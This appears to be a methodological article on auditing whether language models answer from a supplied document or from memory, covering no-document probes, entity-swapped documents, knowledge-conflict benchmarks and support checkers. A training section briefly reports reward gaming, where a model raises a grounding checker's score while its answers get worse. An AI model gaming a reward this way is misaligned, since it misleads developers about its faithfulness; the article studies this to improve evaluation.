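# Editing Source Documents to Test Whether a Language Model's Answers Follow Them

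## What the test is for, and the ideas it rests on

People often ask a language model about a text they supply with the question, such as a contract, a medical guideline, or a page that a search engine has just fetched. The model also learned a lot in training and can answer many of the same questions without the text, so you can't tell from an answer alone which source it came from. An auditor (anyone who has to check the model) can find out by document editing, which means changing the text, asking the same question again, and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

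*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a question about whom the US fought in the First World War. Given a passage containing the words "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917", the model answers "Germany". When the auditor changes only "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage and asks again, the model still answers "Germany".

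This example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The passage is the *source document*, the text given to the model with the question (researchers also call it the context). *Parametric knowledge* is what the model learned in training and can state without any document; the name comes from the parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. "Germany" is the *memory answer*, which the model gives from parametric knowledge alone. "Taiwan" is the *document answer*, which the document supports, true or not. When the two differ, there is a *knowledge conflict*, and the edited copy that produces it is an *altered document*. Some researchers use "knowledge conflict" more broadly. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeats a survey's division into three kinds, which adds clashes between two passages in the same prompt and clashes within the model's memory, where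 rewording a question changes the answer. Only clashes between document and memory are relevant here.

Nobody needs a model that believes in a war with Taiwan. The altered document stands in for documents that differ from memory for honest reasons, above all because the world has changed. Fouilhé and colleagues give the case of football: Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match has an outdated memory answer and can only get the question right by taking the answer from the document. (Whether a model should follow a document that is false is a separate question, and depends on what its users have asked of it.)

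The failure is common enough to be worth testing for. Longpre and colleagues tested a version of Google's T5 only on questions it had answered correctly from the unedited passage. After they edited the passage, the model still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time when trained on one set of questions, and up to 75% when trained on another. T5 is old, but Fouilhé and colleagues ran a similar test on 31 models, some of them recent, by putting a single false sentence before the question. On average, the models gave the memorized answer on 30% of prompts about capital cities and 58% of prompts about official languages. All 31 are open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

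### Why a correct answer proves little

If the auditor had stopped after the first question, she would have learned almost nothing about whether the model reads the passage. The passage and the model's memory both give "Germany", so a model that reads carefully and one that ignores the passage will give the same answer. With the altered passage, reading should produce "Taiwan" and recall should produce "Germany", so a single answer can greatly change the odds that the model is reading the passage.

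Even a correct citation doesn't show that the model took its answer from the cited document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says the same. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have recalled the answer and then found a document that agrees. The output is identical either way. The paper therefore counts a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. Most evaluations check only whether the document supports the statement.

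To see whether the second can fail in practice, Wallat and colleagues took short statements that a model called Command R+ had cited (phrases of a few words, such as "Emperor penguin"), pasted them into other documents, and asked the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, and in 57% when the model had earlier marked it as relevant but hadn't cited it. They take this as a sign that the model often settles on an answer first and matches words afterwards. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it comes from one model and because it isn't absurd to cite a document about penguins, with "Emperor penguin" added at the end, for a claim about penguins. Still, the 57% makes it hard to treat a correct citation as proof that the model used the document.

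### Change one thing and compare

The test is a controlled experiment. The auditor changes one fact in the document, keeps the question the same, and compares the answers. If nothing else differs between the two runs, the edit must have caused any systematic difference in the answers.

The question has to stay fixed because an auditor who rewrote it along with the document couldn't tell which edit had changed the answer. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence the same and varied only the phrasing of the question, for example by opening it with "Of course". In one model, Qwen3-14B, this shifted the share of memory answers by as much as 95 percentage points.

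There is more than one way to choose the new fact. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) tests a method that converts a document into a small set of extra model weights, and it uses three kinds of passage to check that the answers come from the converted document. The first is a pair of copies that differ in a single name, number or date. Each copy contains a different invented value, and the model is asked the same question about both. It can't have memorized either value, so if it gives the right one for each copy, it must have got it from that copy. The second kind describes people and places that don't exist. The third, called a knowledge conflict, is edited to contradict a fact that the model already answered correctly unaided. A passage about a fictional person shows whether the model can take an answer from a text when it has nothing else to go on, but only a knowledge conflict shows whether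 it does so when it remembers a different answer.

For the same reason, an auditor needs to know that the model has a memorized answer that could compete with the document's. Fouilhé and colleagues found that some of the smaller models almost never gave the memorized answer about who wrote a book, but these models couldn't name the author without a document either. Their results therefore don't show that they followed the document over memory. An auditor can check for a memorized answer by asking the question without a document, which is called the *no-document probe*.

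Another option is to delete the evidence instead of contradicting it. This produces an *evidence-removed document*, a copy without the information needed to answer. Deletion alone is a poor test of where an answer came from. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied methods that score each part of a document largely by how much the response changes without it. When a fact is already in the model's weights, removing the sentence that supports it may not change the response, so the sentence scores near zero. The same score could also mean that the sentence was irrelevant. Evidence-removed documents are better suited to testing whether the model declines to answer when the document no longer contains the answer, which is called *abstention*. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) builds an abstention benchmark that pairs every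 question with one document that is sufficient to answer it and one that isn't.

Even with a careful edit, an answer can show that the document didn't determine the output without showing why. A model that answers "Germany" when given the Taiwan passage may have ignored the passage, or it may have processed the passage and rejected it as absurd, as a historian would. Rejection is more likely when the substitute is implausible.

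### Faithful, factually correct, rated as supported

Three properties of an answer are easy to confuse. An answer is *faithful* if it follows the document given, whether or not the document is true. It is *factually correct* if it is true, whatever the document contains. It is *rated as supported* if a *support checker*, an automatic scorer that is usually a language model, classifies it as supported by the document.

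On the Taiwan passage, the faithful answer is "Taiwan", even though the historically correct answer is "Germany". On the unedited passage, a model that answers "Germany" purely from memory is correct and will be rated as supported, but it hasn't followed the document, because it would have given the same answer whatever the document contained.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write down a related distinction formally. They break an answer into claims $c$ and compare each claim with a reference $R$, where $R \models c$ means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim and $R \models \neg c$ that it contradicts the claim. One criterion flags an answer if any claim lacks support:

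$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

The other flags it only for a contradiction or a false specific:

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and false}$$

The two criteria give the same result for a plain correct answer, a wrong answer that contradicts the reference, and a correct answer with a false detail added. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, because only the first criterion flags it.

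Both formulas need care when an auditor applies them to edited documents. The second counts any contradiction of the reference as an error, which is sensible when the reference is true. If the Taiwan passage replaces $R$, though, the formula counts "Germany" as a factual error, so the auditor has to score truth against the world, not the altered document. The first formula describes what a perfect support checker would compute. It compares two texts and doesn't measure how the model arrived at one of them.

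Actual checkers make a fair number of mistakes. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, uses two language models to judge whether answers are grounded in a document. On 320 answers that humans had also rated, the two models agreed with the humans 76% and 72% of the time. A judge that approved every answer would have scored higher, because the humans had accepted nearly four in five. Such a judge would catch no bad answers, so the benchmark's judges were chosen by a measure that gives catching bad answers as much weight as approving good ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges of citations accepted claims that the cited passage didn't justify.

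Checkers can also reject faithful answers. This is a particular problem with edited documents, because a checker built on a language model has parametric knowledge too, and that knowledge may conflict with the edits. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, swapped the reference answers that judges were told to grade against. In one example, the judge marked an answer naming Lando Norris as incorrect although the reference in its prompt also named Lando Norris. The effect varied greatly between judges. With randomly chosen replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance level, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

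### Why training makes the test necessary

Besides having models imitate good examples, developers now train them to stick to their sources in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward can come from a fixed rule, a support checker, or a learned model of human preferences. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the last of these. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the weights to favour the better answer in each pair.

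*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) builds part of its reward from the question "Is the answer supported by the context, regardless of whether it seems factually correct?" The question is well chosen, but if the training documents are true and the model already knows what they say, an answer from memory gets the same reward as one from the document. The model may then learn to produce whatever the checker scores highly without depending on the document any more than before. Sometimes the answers also get worse. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the share of its sentences that a checker found supported. The reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, while a separate measure of whether the answers contained the right facts fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

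A rising reward therefore can't establish that a model has become more faithful. Altering the document can at least test the claim, because the answer from memory then disagrees with the document. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tested its model on passages that contradict common knowledge, and adding the support question to the reward worked better than rewarding correct answers alone. *Search From the Start* (2026) ran a similar test on a model trained from the beginning with retrieved text. It took 1,000 facts from the training documents, supplied passages with either the true value or a false one (Einstein's birth year as 1889 instead of 1879), and measured how far the passage moved the model's preference between the two. In a further test on question answering, the model was better than its comparison model at giving the answer that an altered passage supported. It also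 did worse with no passage at all, so some of the gain may reflect weaker memory rather than stronger use of the document.

An auditor also cannot assume that further training will reduce memory answers. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This training lowered the share of memory answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family, but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3.

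### The steps of an audit

An auditor who wants to know whether a model's answers follow its documents works through these steps in order:

1. Ask each question without a document and record the memory answer.
2. Alter the document so that it supports a different answer, and check that the new answer is the only one it supports.
3. Make an evidence-removed copy, and find an unrelated document to swap in as a control.
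4. Settle the wording of the instruction that tells the model which source should win, and keep it the same throughout.
5. Put the same question to the model with each version of the document, and sort the replies into document answers, memory answers, other answers and abstentions.
6. Work out the *follow rate*, the share of altered documents on which the model gives the document answer, and the *memorization ratio*, the original answers divided by original plus substitute answers.
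7. Compare the results with those on a published benchmark whose documents and instructions resemble the intended use.
8. If someone claims that training made the model more faithful, run all of this on the model from before the training as well.
9. Look for ways in which the model could have passed without relying on the document.

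## Finding out what the model answers without the document

The no-document probe comes first because an altered document creates a knowledge conflict only if the model already holds the original answer. Questions the model can't answer unaided inflate the follow rate. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models false passages about news events and told them to give the answer they believed correct. DeepSeek-V3 gave the planted answer on 80% of questions overall. The rate was 91.6% on questions it had failed to answer correctly unaided and, calculated from the totals, about 63% on those it had answered correctly.

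The auditor also needs to know what the model answers from memory before she edits the document, because that answer may be wrong. If she happens to choose the same wrong answer as her replacement, the edited document will match the model's memory, and she can't tell whether the model read the answer or recalled it.

### Running the probe

The auditor asks the model each question without the document, using the same wording, model version and settings that she will use later with it. She also has to give the model a way to decline. Lai and Huang instruct the model to use only its own knowledge and to reply with a fixed phrase if it doesn't know the answer. Without that option the model may guess, and the auditor can't tell a guess from an answer the model remembers.

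Some models hardly ever decline to answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked eight models a set of questions called PopQA without giving them any document. ChatGPT replied "Unknown" to 11.0% of the questions, GPT-4 to 0.5% and Llama2-70B to none. Llama2-70B got 57.0% wrong, and many of those wrong answers were presumably guesses.

Asking several times helps to separate guesses from memories. A model generates text by choosing each word from a probability distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, so it yields one answer and hides the runner-up. Sampling at a higher temperature, a setting that gives less likely words more of a chance, shows whether the answer is stable. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) links unstable answers to training texts that contradict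 each other about a fact. The measure used there is semantic entropy, which in its simplest form is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of sampled answers that have meaning $i$. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they scatter.

A simpler rule is to accept a memory answer if at least four of five samples give it. If the model gives that answer with probability $p$ each time, the answer passes with probability $5p^4(1-p) + p^5$, which is 92% for $p = 0.9$ and 34% for $p = 0.6$. With only one sample, the answer with $p = 0.6$ would pass 60% of the time.

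The auditor can then sort the questions. In this invented example, she asks four models for the capital of Australia, five times each.

| Model | Answers without a document | Label | With an altered document that gives "Sydney" | With the unedited document ("Canberra") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra 5 | known | conflict | agreement |
| B | Sydney 4, Canberra 1 | wrong | agreement | conflict |
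| C | declines 4, Melbourne 1 | unknown | nothing to compete | nothing to compete |
| D | Canberra 3, Sydney 2 | unstable | unclear | unclear |

The Sydney document tests only model A in the way the auditor intended. B answers "Sydney" from memory, so the same answer with the document doesn't show whether B read it or ignored it. She can test B with a third city, such as Perth, or with the unedited document, which already contradicts B's remembered answer. With C, she can test whether the model picks up an answer from a text. For D, she should set the question aside or report it separately.

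Researchers treat the wrong answers in different ways. Lai and Huang group them with abstentions as "unknown", although they record the two separately. Xie and colleagues discard the abstentions but keep the wrong answers, because a wrong answer is also stored in the model's weights. Keeping the wrong answers seems better for testing whether a model follows its document, since a false memory can compete with a document just as a true one can.

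Xie and colleagues also check how firm each memory is. They have the model write out the background to its answer, give that text back to it as a document, and ask again. On PopQA, between 2.3% and 16.6% of the answers changed, depending on the model, and they dropped those items. The check is lenient, because a model that follows whatever document it gets will repeat its answer even if its memory was weak.

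### How TriState-Bench labels its items

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TriState-Bench, a benchmark that re-sorts its items for each model. It draws on 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. Each fact comes with a list of accepted forms of the answer, three wordings of the question, a correct document and an incorrect one.

The model answers all three wordings without a document, once by greedy decoding and then several times by sampling. A wording counts as matched if the greedy answer and enough of the samples are right. It counts as missed if the greedy answer is wrong and few or none of the samples are right. Any other result is uncertain, so a wrong greedy answer never counts as a match, even if many samples happen to be right. A fact is labeled "right" only if all three wordings match and "wrong" only if all three miss,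 and Jiang and colleagues drop all other facts. An auditor who uses this scheme has to choose the two sample thresholds and should report them.

Across four models, the share of facts labelled "wrong" ranged from 11.1% to 20.3%, so one set of labels wouldn't have fitted them all. Jiang and colleagues then pair the labelled facts with documents to produce three states, with 400 items in each:

- *correction*, where the memory is wrong and the document is right;
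- *resistance*, where the memory is right and the document is wrong;
- *agreement*, where both are right.

They leave out the case in which both are wrong, because the benchmark is meant for methods that blend two sets of probabilities, the model's own without the document and those it produces with it. A weight $\tau$ moves the output from memory ($\tau = 0$) to document ($\tau = 1$). For a true answer and a false one, let $\ell$ be the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true one. Then

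$$\ell(\tau) = (1-\tau)\,\ell_{\text{memory}} + \tau\,\ell_{\text{document}}$$

Some weighted average of the two terms will recover the true answer if either term favours it, but none can if both terms are negative, because every weighted average is then negative too.

An auditor testing whether a model follows its document has no such reason to drop items that the model answers wrongly from memory. If the memory answer is "Sydney" and the document gives "Perth", both are false, but they differ, so the reply still shows which one the model used. She would also have to reverse the scoring on resistance items, where Jiang and colleagues give credit for the true answer and therefore for not following the document.

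The label "wrong" means that the model missed the right answer, but its wrong answers may have varied between attempts. For some correction items, the model may therefore have no definite answer from memory for the document to override.

Scoring the probe and the main test by different rules can also mislead. The probe accepts the right answer anywhere in the output, while the benchmark's main score requires an exact match. This is probably why Mistral-7B scored only 71.75% without any document on facts that the probe had labelled "right". An auditor who assumed a 100% baseline for resistance items would blame the false documents for errors the model also made without them. It is safer to score both by the same rule.

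### Memory answers that have gone stale

Memory answers that someone else has published are not a reliable substitute for the probe, because they may not match those of the model being tested. Xie and colleagues' data, now known as ConflictQA, includes memory answers collected separately from eight models of 2023. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, a study of whether models tell users about a conflict, point out that the memory answers in the part they used reflect GPT-4's behaviour at the time. GPT-4 got 48.7% of the PopQA questions wrong, and a newer model may well answer more of them correctly.

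In one published example, the stored memory answer names Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the conflicting document correctly names Otto Preminger. A newer model that already has the correct answer in memory will answer "Preminger" with or without the document. The test will record that the document overrode the model's memory, even though the two agreed.

Luo and colleagues guard against this with a filter. They put each multiple-choice question to five current models without the document, five times each at temperature 1, and ask for the letter only. For question $q$ and model $m$, let $\hat{a}_{q,m}$ be the share of readable replies that match the stored memory answer. They keep the question only if

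$$\min_m \hat{a}_{q,m} \ge 0.8$$

so every model has to give the expected answer at least 80% of the time. They applied the same threshold when they built their own set from exam-style questions in psychology, economics and health. Of 150 questions, 142 had a wrong option that could support a plausible document, and 86 of those passed the accuracy filter.

The filter shows that the models can pick the right option, which is easier than producing the answer unprompted. With two options, a model that picks at random gets at least four out of five right about 19% of the time. This is a problem for an auditor testing only one model, though hardly for a filter that requires five models to pass together. Luo and colleagues' version of ConflictQA also lists the memory answer as option A. Unless someone shuffles the options, a model can pass just by favouring the first one.

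A new label can also become outdated, because companies update the models they host. Lai and Huang repeat the probe for every model configuration. They recommend recording access dates and, where possible, exact model versions, though they didn't fully do this for their own runs.

### Choosing how to probe, and with which questions

Collecting one answer per question takes little compute, and Lai and Huang chose this method because they want to rerun their benchmark as models and events change. It gives a reasonable estimate of how many questions a model can answer, but it will put some borderline questions in the wrong group. Repeated sampling catches many of these errors, though only for one wording of the question. The wording can matter a great deal, as Fouilhé and colleagues' 95-point swing showed.

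*Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) measures the strength of a model's memory by having ChatGPT paraphrase each question in several ways and checking how consistent the model's answers are. An auditor can then check whether the model follows the document less often as memory gets stronger, which a label of "known" or "unknown" can't show. The method requires extra model calls, and a paraphrase may slightly change the question's meaning. Consistent answers also aren't necessarily correct, since a model can give the same wrong answer to every version.

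The date of an event is only a rough guide to whether a model can answer a question about it without the document, so questions about events after the training cutoff still need the probe. Lai and Huang's models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of such questions correctly. Part of the reason may be that a question about a recent event can ask about an older fact. On events before the cutoff, the models answered between 749 and 1,422 of 1,825 questions correctly (41% to 78%).

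A recent event can replace an old fact or create a new one. If it replaced one, as the 2026 World Cup final did, a true document about the event conflicts with an older model's memory without any editing. If it created a new fact, the model has no earlier answer that could conflict with the document, so the question tests only whether the model can read. Both kinds of question stop being useful for this once newer models have trained on the news.

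Facts about invented people and places don't go out of date, and they can also be used to test whether a model makes up an answer when the text has none. They don't conflict with the model's memory, although an invented value does if it replaces a real fact the model knows. Even with invented facts, asking the question without the document is worthwhile because it shows how often the model guesses correctly. If the answer is a month, that could easily be one time in twelve.

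### Comparing models that know different things

Filtering leaves each model with its own set of questions. Xie and colleagues kept 3,787 PopQA items for Vicuna-33B and 9,544 for GPT-4. A model with broader knowledge is left with more questions about obscure facts, and its answers to those may be easier to change. A difference in follow rates can therefore come from the questions as much as from the models.

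Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an auditor gives two models 100 altered documents. Without the documents, model A gives the original answer to 80 of the questions and model B to 50, and 45 questions are in both groups.

| Share of document answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 74 of 100 (74%) | 81 of 100 (81%) |
| Questions the model knows | 55 of 80 (69%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
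| Questions both models know | 27 of 45 (60%) | 30 of 45 (67%) |

B gives the document answer more often than A across all 100 questions, partly because it knows less. It gives that answer on 48 of the 50 questions it doesn't know, where it had little knowledge to conflict with the document. A comes out ahead when each model is scored only on the questions it knows, but only because A's set includes 35 questions that B doesn't know, and A gives the document answer on 28 of them. B leads again on the 45 questions that both know. This last comparison is the only one that uses the same questions for both models and where the document conflicts with what both know, but the gap is just three answers, which could easily be chance.

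Comparing models only on shared questions shrinks the test set. Luo and colleagues lost 56 of their 142 questions by requiring all five models to pass, and adding a sixth model might have removed more. The remaining questions are also likely to be about the most familiar facts, while the documents people ask about are often obscure. An auditor who compares models should therefore report results on the shared set, to rank the models, and on each model's own set, to describe how it behaves across all the questions it passes, along with the number of questions in each set.

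## Altering the document so that it gives a different answer

After recording the answers the model gives from memory, the auditor can write documents that contradict them. Most researchers do this by swapping one name for another. A program can easily edit thousands of passages this way, but a careless swap can leave the old answer in the text or make the passage implausible. The test may then wrongly suggest that a model doesn't use the documents it is given.

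### Swapping one name for another

Longpre and colleagues treat each test item as a triple $(q, c, a)$: a question, a source document and the answer that the document supports. Substitution keeps $q$ and turns the item into $(q, c', a')$, where $c'$ is the altered document and $a'$ the new document answer. As a procedure:

1. Find the answer entity. Run a named-entity recognizer (a program that marks names, dates and numbers) over $c$ and look for $a$ among the marked phrases. If it isn't there, drop the item.
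2. Record its type: person, date, number, organization or location.
3. Draw a replacement $a'$ from a list, following a fixed rule.
4. Replace every mention of $a$ in $c$ with $a'$.
5. Check that $c'$ supports $a'$ and no other answer. If it doesn't, drop the item.

The rule in step 3 determines what the test measures. Longpre and colleagues define four such rules and illustrate them with a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven. They had people grade 80 to 100 passages for each rule. The graders judged fluency by whether the new name fitted grammatically. To check correctness, they highlighted the words that answered the question, and the researchers compared these with the recorded answer.

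| Rule | Source of the replacement | New guard of the gates | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Same type | Answers of the same type in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Different type | Answers of another type in the dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not graded |
| Popularity | Entities of the same type within a chosen range of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
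| Alias | Other names for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |

Replacing the answer in the document with another of the same type is the basic test of whether the model follows the document over its memory. Replacing it with an answer of a different type tests whether the model detects nonsense, so keeping the original answer in that case may be reasonable.

The popularity rule tests whether a model adopts a famous name more readily than an obscure one. Longpre and colleagues sorted people into five groups by page views and substituted one from each group, in turn, into the same passage. When the original answer had also appeared in the model's training questions, the model gave the document answer more often if the replacement was famous. The same model may therefore have different follow rates on two sets of altered documents if one set has a larger share of famous names.

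Alias substitution is a control because it changes the text without changing the fact. Simon Peter and Saint Peter are the same person, so swapping one name for the other doesn't contradict what the model remembers, and either name counts as correct. If the model still answers wrongly, a knowledge conflict can't be the reason. On questions it had answered correctly before the swap, Longpre and colleagues' T5 model gave an answer scored as matching neither name at least 15% of the time. Some of these answers were correct but worded in a way that the strict scoring rejected. Even so, an auditor who saw the same number of stray answers after a same-type swap would be wrong to blame them all on the knowledge conflict.

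The control can also go wrong. In one printed example, apparently an alias swap, the question is about what lies east of the Jordan River. The recorded replacement for "Jordan" is "His Airness", a nickname of the basketball player Michael Jordan, and the edited passage describes "the His Airness River". The program presumably mistook the country for the player, then renamed the river as well.

The unedited passages scored only 91% for correctness, meaning agreement between the graders and the recorded answer, so the edits can't account for all of the 18% shortfall after same-type swaps. With so few passages per rule, the nine-point gap in correctness could be partly chance, though the 14-point gap in fluency is too large for that to be likely. Either way, a model that read these passages exactly as the graders did would get a follow rate of 82%, and an auditor who takes 100% as the ceiling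 will underrate it.

Some of the bad swaps happen because the types are too broad. "1000 sq metres" counts as a number, so a passage about American agriculture ended up with "1000 sq metres farmers". *Context or Knowledge* (2026) avoids this by taking each replacement from the other real values of the same relation, such as replacing one capital with another. It cycles through the list in a fixed order, so anyone who repeats the test gets the same edits. It also keeps all versions of a document to the same number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text, so a difference in length can't explain a difference in the answers. This rules out some facts because they have no replacement of the right length.

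### What a current pipeline produces, and what its checks miss

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, automate the whole procedure. They start with 174,640 questions and passages from two older datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and end with 99,094 altered documents, a success rate of 56.7%. (An AI agent ran the project and drafted the paper, under the supervision of researchers who checked and revised it.)

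Their program collects 76,953 names, dates and numbers from SQuAD's passages and sorts them into eight types. For each question, it looks for a marked phrase that equals the answer, contains it, lies within it or overlaps with it. It then draws a replacement of the same type, trying up to five times to find one between 0.3 and 3 times as long as the original. Finally, it replaces every occurrence of the marked phrase.

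In 48,412 of the 75,546 failures, the answer matched no marked phrase, usually because it was a description, a yes or no, or a common noun. Another 13,272 items had no passage to edit, and the success rate would be 61.4% without them. In 12,064 cases the program found no suitable replacement. The remaining 1,798 failed for less common reasons, such as an answer that was too short or a replacement that was already in the passage.

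The first of these reasons should worry an auditor whose users ask about contracts or medical guidelines. If a question asks when a tenant may withhold rent, the answer is a condition rather than a name, so this kind of pipeline will drop the question. The remaining questions test whether the model can pick up a name or a date, which may be easier than picking up an exception to a rule.

Every altered document also has to pass six checks:

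- the replacement is in the new passage;
- the passage has changed;
- it has at least 50 characters;
- the replacement wasn't in the original passage;
- the replaced phrase occurred no more than ten times;
- the replacement has at least two characters.

Ju and colleagues then ran an automatic audit of 200 items. All of them passed, but the earlier steps had already made this nearly certain. The audit checked whether the replacement was present, the original phrase was gone, the passage had changed, and its length was still reasonable. The 200 items also came only from SQuAD, and Ju and colleagues note that the checks don't assess grammar or whether the passage makes sense.

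Two of their three printed examples come from TriviaQA, and both have problems. One passage gives the birthplace of the actor David Soul as Chicago, Illinois. The program replaced "Chicago" with "Amritsar", which is also a city, so his birthplace became "Amritsar, Illinois" and a baseball team mentioned later became "the Amritsar White Sox". Both phrases pass every string check, but an attentive reader can infer the original city from either one.

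The other problem is worse. The question is which island group uses the rufiyaa, and the recorded document answer is Sri Lanka, but the printed snippet still reads "The rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives". This may be a mistake in the paper rather than in the data. The matching step could also cause it, because it accepts a phrase that contains the answer. If the program had marked "Republic of Maldives", it would have replaced that phrase and left a plain "Maldives" elsewhere unchanged, and none of the checks searches for the original answer itself. A model that is given such a document and answers "the Maldives" has followed the text, but the scoring would count its answer as coming from memory.

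Ju and colleagues also acknowledge that the program doesn't resolve references, so if it replaces a man's name with a woman's, it leaves "he" unchanged in the rest of the passage.

### Rewriting the passage so that it makes sense

Word-for-word swaps may make models look less responsive to documents than they are. Xie and colleagues replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in one sentence to get "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". When asked for the capital of the USA, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The edited sentence keeps the references to the USA and the Washington Monument, which both point to the original answer.

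They therefore had ChatGPT write a new passage for each false answer instead of editing an old one. For the answer "Jeff Dean", for example, it made up evidence that he was the chief scientist of Google DeepMind. A second model then checked that each passage implied its answer, and a hand check of 200 of its decisions found 99% correct. The models mostly gave the document answer when given the generated passages, whereas with substituted names they often answered from memory, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. When Xie and colleagues supplied two generated passages that both contradicted the model's memory, the memorization ratio on PopQA was between 1.7% and 15.8% across the eight models.

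These models are from 2023, but it is still true that whether a model appears to follow the document can depend on who wrote the edit. In two model families, the larger model was also more likely than the smaller one to keep its answer from memory after a name swap. Xie and colleagues suspect that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent text. If so, clumsy edits make models that are better at reading look less faithful to the document, and an auditor who compares a small model with a large one may rank them wrongly.

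Coherence may not be the whole explanation, though. One generated passage makes Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France. It names Néma twice, cites an official government website and mentions a royal palace. The passage is more coherent than one made by swapping a single word, but it also repeats the claim and adds supporting details. Xie and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effects of coherence, repetition and supporting detail. The passage also shows that coherent text can be very implausible.

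In *COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026), GPT-4o-mini chooses a replacement of the same type and then rewrites the passage as little as possible, changing only the name and any words that depend on it grammatically. This should correct a "he" that ought to be "she", but it won't necessarily correct "Amritsar, Illinois" when "Amritsar" replaces "Chicago", because "Illinois" doesn't depend on "Chicago" grammatically and the prompt requires everything else to stay the same. An auditor who uses a similar prompt should also ask for changes to the facts that depend on the answer.

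Kehelella and Dutta make these pairs in order to train small models, and they test each pair on the larger model that serves as the teacher. They keep it only if the teacher gives the intended answer and the altered passage makes that answer more predictable. A simple way to measure the second condition is

$$g = \log P(a' \mid q, c') - \log P(a' \mid q)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to the new answer with and without the document. If it rises from 1% to 60%, $g$ is about 4.1 in natural logarithms. If $g$ is near zero, the model would have been about as likely to give the answer anyway.

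This filter is sensible for training, but an auditor who applied it with the model under test would spoil the result, because she would throw out the documents that the model did not follow. She needs a different model or a person to decide whether an edit works.

### Revisions that people really made

An auditor can look for an existing change instead of inventing one. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built a dataset called VitaminC from Wikipedia's revision history. Most revisions only correct grammar or change the style, so the researchers used a classifier to select, from about 200 million revisions, the sentences most likely to contain a factual change. Annotators examined 304,671 selected sentences and judged that 107,056 (35%) contained one.

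For each of these revisions, annotators wrote two claims where possible, one that only the old sentence supported and one that only the new sentence supported. One revision changed the sales figure for the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the annotators wrote one claim that sales were below 5 million and another that they were above it. They avoided copying figures where they could, so that a model couldn't succeed just by matching words between claim and sentence. A classifier trained on an older fact-checking dataset changed its verdict on only 56% of the pairs.

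Both versions of such a sentence read naturally, because a Wikipedia editor wrote each of them as a statement of fact. This avoids the trouble with Amritsar, but the auditor can't choose which fact changes. A model trained since 2021 may also have seen both versions, so she has to run the no-document probe to learn which one, if either, it has memorized. The items are claims to confirm or reject, so she must rewrite them to test open questions.

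VitaminC also contains sentences that annotators altered by hand, alongside real revisions. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that 33.4% of VitaminC's 488,904 pairs of claim and sentence use these altered sentences. Schuster and colleagues added them because real revisions mostly concern facts that change often or are prone to error. About 47% of the real revisions change a number. Each piece of evidence is a single sentence, with a median length of 26 words, so good results on VitaminC are a poor guide to how a model handles a 40-page contract.

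### Changing numbers by degrees, and using invented values in pairs

The auditor can control how wrong the document is by changing its numbers. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures from the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. It also made slight, significant and comical changes to names and places, such as turning Bob Green into Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle and Blob Lawnface, respectively.

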